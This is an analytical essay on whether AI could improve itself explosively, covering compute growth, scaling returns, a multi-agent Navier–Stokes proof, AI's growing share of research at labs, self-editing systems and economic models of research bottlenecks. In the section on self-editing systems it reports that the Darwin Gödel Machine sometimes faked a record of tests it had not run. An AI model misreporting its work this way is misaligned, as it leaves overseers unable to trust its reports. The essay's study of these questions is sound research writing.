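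Stealing computing power would be less useful than it looked in 2008. Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange data, and most home and office computers can't take part. Renting works, but on a smaller scale than the condition requires. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one SpaceXAI data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

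Most growth in compute comes from new chips, and it is fast but not sudden. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports a plan that would bring that company to nearly 1.44 million chips, a little under twice its previous total. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year needs more than three years to multiply it by a hundred.

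The largest developers also have less and less room to expand, because their compute is growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which roughly triples each year. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the rest of the world double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

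So this half of the condition is close to true for the largest companies, and may become truer, but it doesn't hold for their individual models. It would fail completely for a new kind of AI that needed much less compute than today's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month, and expects another site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Anyone who discovered a better method that needed as much compute as GPT-4 would therefore have a large hardware overhang. The overhang would be far larger for Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like AI, which would need only a gaming card.

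### What a bigger model gains

The rest of the condition depends on how much an AI gains from extra compute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky listed larger brains, faster brains and better designs as things an AI could gain by reinvesting its intelligence. More hardware alone makes the first two possible, because it allows an AI developer to train a larger model or run the same one faster. It also allows more copies to run at once. Larger models, faster models and more copies bring very different gains.

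In 2020, researchers at OpenAI made the first well-known measurement of the gain from larger models. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowered it by about a fifth. Small differences in loss went with large differences in what models could do, and loss, like a chess rating, is not a natural unit of intelligence, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that scaling was very poor.

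Progress since then is a better guide. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly a hundredfold every three years. Developers have now made about two such hundredfold increases, and neither led to an explosion while it was happening. But developers also improved their methods and data over this period, so compute explains only part of the progress.

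For a rough calculation, suppose a model trained with twice the compute and twice the efficiency is as good as one trained with four times the compute. The previous section's estimates of software progress ranged from about threefold to tenfold a year. Combined with a fivefold annual increase in compute, that gives a total gain of 15-fold to 50-fold a year. A sudden hundredfold increase in compute would then be worth between about 1.2 years (log 100 / log 50) and 1.7 years (log 100 / log 15) of recent progress.

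That would be a real jump, although smaller than the two years of progress in Greenblatt's definition of a sudden advance. Another year and a half of progress might change little for an AI well below the average person, but it might be enough to start an explosion if the AI were already just short of doing original AI research. The estimate also depends on developers having enough good data for the larger model and on their methods still working at that size.

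The jump would not be instant either, because the largest models take months to train. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI expects that growth to slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

### The slide and the edge

Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 2021, in a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Tallinn tried to restate Yudkowsky's view using the image of a pit. An AI that comes close enough to the edge of general intelligence falls in and improves catastrophically fast. Tallinn thought that self-improvement could take an AI there, but that simply scaling up a machine-learning experiment would also be enough.

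Yudkowsky replied that these were two separate claims. One was that an AI somewhat above the best humans would go over the edge, and he was confident of it. His example was a John von Neumann who could read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself. The edge might be lower, perhaps even below human level, but he was less sure of that. The other claim was that, before the edge, there might be a "slide", a stretch in which an AI gets much better just from more parallel hardware or longer training. His theory did not determine how steep the slide would be, or whether an AI would go over the edge while still on it.

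He then weakened the scenario by arguing that methods that scale well are likely to achieve interesting things first, so the first AI to come near the edge is likely to be one that more hardware can push over it. He also admitted that in the 2010s deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

The history of language models supports him on the first point. Developers kept investing in them largely because the models kept improving with more compute, so the first AI to reach the level of an average person is unlikely to be one that "scales very poorly". But an AI can scale well without improving suddenly. By the estimate above, a hundredfold increase in compute has been worth less than two years of progress, and developers have needed almost three years to supply it. So far, AI has improved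 fairly gradually as compute has grown, and the speed at which companies build data centres has limited the pace.

### Faster thinking

In 2008, Yudkowsky also expected an overhang in speed. A processor core ran at about two billion steps a second, roughly 20 million times the rate of a neuron, which fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in about a second must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's huge number of parallel connections mostly served to make up for this slowness, by storing answers that a faster machine could work out when it needed them. If so, a medium-sized cluster with the right program might think far faster than a person, and the best thinking on Earth would suddenly happen at computer speed.

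One reader of the post objected that the brain does use its parallel connections to compute. Language models fit this objection better than Yudkowsky's guess, because each token takes an enormous number of calculations, which use up most of a chip's speed. In the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 10,000 copies of a model produced roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or around 30 words. People speak at two or three words a second, so the copies were perhaps ten times as fast as speech, far short of 20 million times.

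More hardware would not speed up such an AI much. A model must finish each token before it starts the next, and spreading the work over more chips helps less and less because the chips must wait for one another's results. A hundred times the hardware therefore doesn't make one model think a hundred times as fast. A different design might speed up in proportion to its hardware, and then Yudkowsky's hardware overhang would remain.

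Developers can also let a model think longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the model's accuracy in competition mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute it used for thinking. Each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of correct answers, until few questions were left to get right. Yudkowsky associated such logarithmic returns with Deep Blue.

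### Ten thousand copies

A hundred times the hardware would multiply only the number of copies by about a hundred. The clearest case so far is the Navier–Stokes run, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

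On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had started training a new model four days earlier and already called its results a "step change". They set groups of agents, which were copies of the model, to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The agents could run programs, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

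Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving one of the easier problems, a version of the question for fluids without friction, which the Euler equations describe. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

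If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 440 working years. People could hardly have organised that much work in four days. The run is strong evidence that copies can cut the time needed for research on some problems from years to days.

The run also used only a small part of OpenAI's hardware. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly $500 million every 88 hours, so the run used about 1% of its budget for that time. The share is even smaller, about a third of 1%, if OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate. By stopping everything else, OpenAI could have run at least a hundred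 times as many agents on hardware it already had. So the scenario can't depend on a shortage of hardware for running copies.

It is harder to say whether a hundred times as many agents would achieve much more. OpenAI used about 100 agents on the Euler problem and about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes, the same hundredfold increase as in Yudkowsky's condition, and solved a harder problem of the same kind. But the Navier–Stokes agents also had a better model, the Euler solution and ideas that people had helped to pass between groups. OpenAI did not report a comparison in which only the number of agents changed, so nobody can tell how much the extra agents contributed.

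The agents also started from a method that people had developed. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's result relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had used an endless series of layers to build a solution that reached infinite speed, but the force they needed to push the fluid was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were solving related problems with the help of AI, also relied heavily on that work. OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes used a method similar to theirs, although Bubeck said the company's Euler proof was completely different, according to Scientific American. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

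Running more copies of an AI can produce what looks like a leap, even if no copy becomes more capable. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and about 63% with 10,000, so an outsider would see the problem go from hopeless to probably solvable. If each agent's chance is zero, adding more agents doesn't help. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on one another's work, so they could do better than agents working alone. They could also be sure when they had succeeded, because a computer can check a proof. Many other kinds of work have no such check, and AI research also needs compute for experiments, which more agents would have to share.

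Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that greater numbers could make up for lower intelligence, pointing out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, though their combined brains are about as large. The Navier–Stokes run is evidence against a strong form of that view, since thousands of copies that exchanged only messages solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. But each copy was already far better at mathematics than an average person. The AI in the scenario is at best about as capable as an average person. 10,000 average people would not have found the proof, and they probably wouldn't work out a theory of intelligence in 88 hours either. Extra copies of such an AI would do a lot of ordinary work, which could change the economy without making the AI any better at redesigning itself.

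The closest thing to a leap in general ability in this episode came from training the new model, before the 10,000 agents started. OpenAI describes the model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was itself one of the strongest models in the world. OpenAI's account does not include how much compute the training used or how much of the improvement came from new methods.

### Measuring the return on compute

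To test the hardware condition directly, a developer would have to change only the amount of compute. It could use the same method as for its best model to train two smaller versions, one with a tenth of the compute and one with a hundredth. Together they would cost about 11% as much to train as the original. Developers already run experiments at several sizes before a final training run, so much of this would be routine.

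Each version would then do a broad set of ordinary jobs, to measure general ability, and a piece of AI research with a numerical result, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model to a given standard. The developer would run each version as a single agent, as 100 agents and as 10,000, with the same instructions, the same compute for experiments and no human help. The developer could then measure the gain from a bigger model by comparing versions, and the gain from more copies by comparing group sizes.

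The important result would be the exponent relating compute to the speed of AI research. If it stayed near Yudkowsky's 0.25 as models got larger, another hundredfold increase in compute would probably make the AI about three times as fast, and an AI with a k below about 0.3 would still meet his condition. If the exponent rose with size, or if the largest model made discoveries that no number of smaller ones could, more hardware alone might enable the next model to start an intelligence explosion.

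## Must an AI understand how it works to pass human level?

Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI that becomes more capable without learning to improve AI, so extra hardware would threaten it mainly by producing a model that could do AI research. Yudkowsky attributed the AI's inability to improve AI to a lack of insight into its own workings. Such insight can mean at least three abilities, and an AI can have one of them without the others.

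### Introspection, interpretability and research ability

Introspection is the ability to report accurately on one's own internal states. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its language models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. The model gave the correct sum, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one instead of the steps it had used. In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers planted the internal pattern for a concept in a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time.

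Insight can also mean understanding a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that are set during training rather than written by a person. Interpretability researchers try to work out what patterns in these numbers do. They can find and adjust some of these patterns, but they can't yet explain a whole large model or make it much more capable by rewriting its parameters by hand.

The ability to do AI research is different again. A researcher thinks of a change to the way people build AI, such as different training data or a new learning rule, then retrains the network and measures whether it has improved. People do this constantly without knowing what a network's parameters mean.

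Yudkowsky's 2008 argument depends on the AI's ability to do AI research. He wrote that the AI in the scenario could not really handle changing itself, "let alone AI theory", and that it lacked the insight "to push itself any further". He also described the programmers as having partial insight, meaning partial knowledge of how to build AI. His textbook test likewise concerns knowledge of AI in general. Introspection would not be enough for an AI to improve itself, since people can describe many of their own thoughts but have never been able to redesign their brains.

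In 2008 there was less reason to separate an AI's ability to understand itself from its ability to build better AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about AI that people would write by hand, and a program such as EURISKO consisted of rules that a person could read. An AI that understood its own rules would have known much of what it needed to write better ones. With neural networks, people write a training program that produces the parameters. An AI can therefore learn to write better training programs without understanding its own parameters any better than its makers do.

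An AI that understood its parameters could still improve much faster, because it could rewrite them directly instead of waiting for a new training run.

### A method that people can push further

If an AI can't do AI research, people have to take it past human level. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers described how they might do this with an "extendible" method, meaning a method of building AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

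1. If people build AI as intelligent as a human, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent this. Otherwise, steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends on step 1.

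Some methods of making an intelligent being are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce a more intelligent being. Human reproduction is one, because parents don't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them. In a 2009 talk covered by The New Atlantis, Chalmers said the same about brain emulation, or copying a human brain into software. A more exact copy is only more like the original brain. Programming is more likely to be extendible, because all known software seems open to improvement, as *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, an Alignment Forum article, points out.

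Chalmers also counted machine learning and artificial evolution as probably extendible, because people could improve the procedure and run it for longer. Nobody has to understand the resulting systems, just as natural selection produced minds without anyone understanding them.

So far, training neural networks fits his definition well. Developers have kept adding compute and data and improving their training methods, and the leading models have become more capable, although nobody can fully explain how they work. The main doubt arises because language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. If this only made them better copies of human writers, it would resemble brain emulation, and further training would bring them closer to human level without taking them past it. Byrnes expects something like this of LLMs.

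In 2023, Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the page perfectly has to work out the prime factors of each large number, which is far more difficult. Learning to predict text therefore doesn't inherently limit a model to human level, although this doesn't guarantee that training will get a model past it.

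Developers also no longer rely only on human examples. In mathematics and programming, a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question how widely this works, since feedback in fields such as biology may be slow, noisy or expensive. But in mathematics, AI has already solved problems that the best humans had failed to solve, and its developers could not have found the solutions by reading its parameters. So in mathematics at least, people have pushed AI past human level without understanding how it works.

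The method may not extend as easily to everything else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) considers the possibility that more compute and data will never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has so far improved along the same curve.

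Chalmers's argument suggests that programmers can probably push AI past the smartest humans in many kinds of work, even if neither they nor the AI understands its parameters. This is part of the development that Yudkowsky ruled out. But the argument also suggests that AI could more easily take over the programmers' work, because if people can extend a method without understanding what it produces, an AI can too.

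### Could an AI surpass the best humans and still not do AI research?

Yudkowsky counters by applying Good's reasoning about machines that design machines to an AI only slightly smarter than the smartest humans. Some humans can do AI research, so an AI that can do whatever the best humans do can do it too, and no longer needs programmers to improve it.

Good's conclusion follows because he defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity. A mild transhuman is better than the smartest humans at most mental work, but not necessarily all of it, and AI research could be an exception. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, but language models are much less consistent. Patel gives the example of an AI mathematician that can't edit videos. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs a further reason why AI research would not be an exception.

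There is a fairly good reason to expect that an AI that passes human level could help design AI. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics, reading papers and analysing data. Developers train their models to do these things, both for their own use and because customers pay for them. An AI would need a very specific weakness to surpass the best people at all of these tasks and still be unable to help design an AI.

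The most likely weakness is in what researchers call taste, which is judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Taste is hard to train because a researcher may need months to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing, and may never learn what would have happened with another. AI might therefore become better than anyone at solving problems while people continue to choose which ones it works on. This limitation is possible for Yudkowsky's mild transhuman but not for I. J. Good's machine.

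Anthropic gives two answers to this objection. The first is that important new ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI can already do much of that work, so AI research could speed up even if models never develop good taste. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

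The first answer also weakens Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a sharp break once AI could do AI theory. If most AI research is trial and error, AI can take it over one task at a time. It could then start improving AI well before it could write a textbook on AI, and there might be no single moment when it gained insight.

### How much of the research AI already does

By May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic counted only production code that it could trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some lines and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but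 those include scripts and experimental code.

Neither number measures how much of the research Claude does. A compiler writes all of a program's machine instructions, but programmers still decide what the program should do. Similarly, engineers at Anthropic usually choose the goal and review the code, even if they no longer type it.

Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 report, which found that Claude was "leading" about 26% of its AI research and development in August. Chan and colleagues give a figure of 1% for March, and describe this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own definition, which is a little weaker. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

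According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The 26% of work that Claude led had reached AL4. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it had reached AL5.

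Small grading errors can't explain a rise from about 1% to 26% in five months. The exact level is less certain, because Claude assessed its own contribution and the figure measures a share of tasks rather than of progress. A company could automate hundreds of small tasks and still depend on a few people for the most important decisions.

METR provides a partial outside check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D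 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

### Where people are still better

Controlled tests show more clearly what AI can do in research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs would speed up far less. But models and people can still be compared fairly, because they all start with the same code.

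In that test, people set the goal and decide how to measure success. Claude agents had more freedom in another experiment, where they worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor (0%) and the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 97%, after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

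The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but cost only about $22 an hour. The experiment shows that AI can do much more than carry out instructions. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the full-sized models Anthropic uses in its products.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic also searched records of researchers working with Claude and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 improved on the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

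These were moments when people had done badly, so a model was unusually likely to beat them. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were an equal mix of both kinds, the April model would win about 42% of the comparisons. People would still be slightly better on average, and probably by more if most of their decisions are good.

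OpenAI's models have similar limits. GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, in which it has to find out why something in an AI project went wrong. Chan and colleagues note that experienced researchers can complete these tasks, though they may need hours or days. These failures matter because a system that improves AI by trial and error has to work out why a trial failed.

AI can be very good at some debugging. When an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. People would normally have needed two or three days. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The rest still failed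 or needed correction.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The titles reflect the same division of labour as Anthropic's tests, with AI doing the work and people directing it.

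### AI systems that edit themselves

Most of this research improves later models, but some experiments let an AI improve the system it is part of, which is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by recursion. More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's carefully planned Friendly AI, but such proofs are so hard to find that nobody has made the machine practical.

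The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune and others described in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of itself and asks it to improve its own program. The system then tests the new version on real software bugs and keeps it if it still works. After 80 rounds, the share of bugs it could fix rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several possible solutions.

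The improved versions were also better at making further improvements, since progress was slower when the researchers had the original version make all the changes. However, the language model's parameters never changed, and people had chosen both the test and the rules for selecting versions. The system also sometimes cheated, for example by faking a record of tests it had not run.

Also in 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built SEAL, a system that lets a model change its own parameters. The model read a passage and wrote study notes, and a training program then used the notes to update its parameters. The model learned to write notes that helped it answer questions without seeing the passage. Its accuracy rose to 47%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones. SEAL made the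 model better at absorbing facts, though it did not show that repeating the process could make the model generally more intelligent.

Commercial systems have made smaller but more useful changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, to rewrite part of the code for training Gemini. The rewritten part ran 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%.

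In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He considers verification an even bigger obstacle, because an AI that can't tell whether its changes are good may stop after one round. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this problem by using bugs with known tests, but nobody has an equally reliable test for general intelligence.

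Clune is more optimistic and has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving AI. He gives a 10% chance of success within two years and a 50% chance within five. Even he thinks people will probably still be needed for some time.

### Do fixed parameters keep a model from modifying itself?

A released model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it. Claude can write code for the next Claude, but this doesn't make the Claude that wrote it more capable. The experiments differ in what the AI changes and in which system benefits.

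| System | What the AI changes | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a fixed model | The same system, from the next round on |
| SEAL | Its own parameters, through notes it writes | The same model |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for training Gemini models | Later Gemini models |
| Claude at Anthropic | Code and experiments for new models | Later Claude models |

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's condition allows the last two, because a model that helps build another model does not change itself. A model that writes better tools for itself changes itself to some extent, but the scenario allows a little self-improvement.

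However, even if each model is fixed, it can help develop the next one, so gains in ability can still speed up progress one generation later. Whether people set the pace depends more on the series of models than on any single model.

The delay between generations lets people examine a new model, reject some of its predecessor's work or decide not to train a successor. They would have fewer chances to do this with an AI that rewrote its parameters while running. Fixed parameters therefore help people keep control, but they don't ensure that progress depends on human researchers.

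Models such as Claude and GPT-6 should count as non-self-modifying in Yudkowsky's sense, but they now have the insight that his scenario requires them to lack. They can do a growing part of AI research, although they understand their own parameters little better than their makers do. They mostly lack the judgement to direct that research, so the scenario now depends on how long they will need people to direct it.

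## What could hold AI-run research to a human pace

Progress could still be slow even if AI systems also learn to direct research and do most of the work of building their successors. A company that gains a million AI researchers does not gain a million times as many chips for their experiments. Large models would still take months to train, and people might still have to do a few essential tasks. Governments or the companies could also decide to go slowly.

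### More researchers, the same chips

AI companies test most of their ideas by training models, so experiments take up a large share of their compute. Extra researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by designing each experiment more carefully, running it on a smaller model and discarding weak ideas before testing them. But the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models, and thinking harder does not replace testing them at that scale.

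The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company will use 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 0.5% more, because it needs both, as a delivery firm needs drivers and vans.

A standard formula shows what σ means when the number of researchers suddenly grows. Let L be the number of researchers and K the compute for experiments, and give both a starting value of 1 and equal weight. Research output is then

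F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1 and L, the number of researchers, grows from 1 to a million, 1/L almost disappears and output rises from 1 to just under 2, a limit it can't exceed however many researchers are added. When σ is 2, the formula becomes F = (½√K + ½√L)², and the same increase in researchers raises output to (0.5 + 500)², or about 250,000.

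| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below one, but the ceiling may be too high to keep progress slow. If σ is 0.9, a million times as many researchers would still do 88 times as much research. A shortage of compute would hold AI-run research near its present speed only if σ were around 0.5 or lower.

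The threshold at σ = 1 matters more for whether an acceleration can keep going. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above one, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort (r), as in the earlier models. When σ is below one, the ceiling limits research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help.

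### Opposite conclusions from the same four firms

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the firms used more of it per employee.

The first model compares compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, and estimates an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. If this estimate is right, researchers and compute can easily replace each other, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

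The second model counts experiments instead of calculations. A test close to the size of the best current models needs more compute each time those models grow. They grew so quickly that the cost of one such test rose faster than wages, even as the price of each calculation fell. Yet the firms devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, so they probably couldn't do without these experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

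The data are too weak to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the firms used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each firm could run, which the second model depends on. It also fits poorly with the later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

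The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe their checks as giving similar results.

The historical record is also limited because it covers a period when compute became plentiful relative to people, whereas automation would make researchers plentiful relative to compute. AI researchers might also get better at learning from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full one, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if it improved along with AI, the ceiling would rise.

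### Waiting for the training run

Training takes time even if the research before it takes none. Suppose a company spends three months developing each new model and three months training it. If AI made development instantaneous, a new model would appear every three months instead of every six. Progress would at most double if each model brought the same improvement as before.

But a company in that position would probably shorten the training. A run lasting one month instead of three uses a third of the compute. At recent rates of software progress, three to ten times a year, researchers would need 6 to 12 months to make up the difference through better methods. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, they would need only about two and a half to five weeks, and the run would finish two months sooner. Companies can also keep training a model they already use, as OpenAI did during its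 work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Long training runs therefore slow each round but don't set a fixed minimum for how long it takes.

A shortage of training compute could be harder to avoid. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. In this case, capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising A further adds nothing.

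Existing methods seem to help large models more than small ones. In one study, methods for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. An AI with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for different methods.

### The tasks left to people

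If people must do part of the research, they limit its pace. Tadepalli (2026) calculates this limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using a model that divides AI research into many necessary tasks. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and a fixed number of people do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could produce alone, where σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another.

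| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

At 90%, the middle column gives the same tenfold limit as Thorstad's example. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an existing model of economic growth under AI. This value makes the ceilings much higher, but any fixed share of human work would still eventually end an acceleration.

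An explosion therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon" to estimate how quickly it shrinks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Five doublings would leave people with about 1% of that work.

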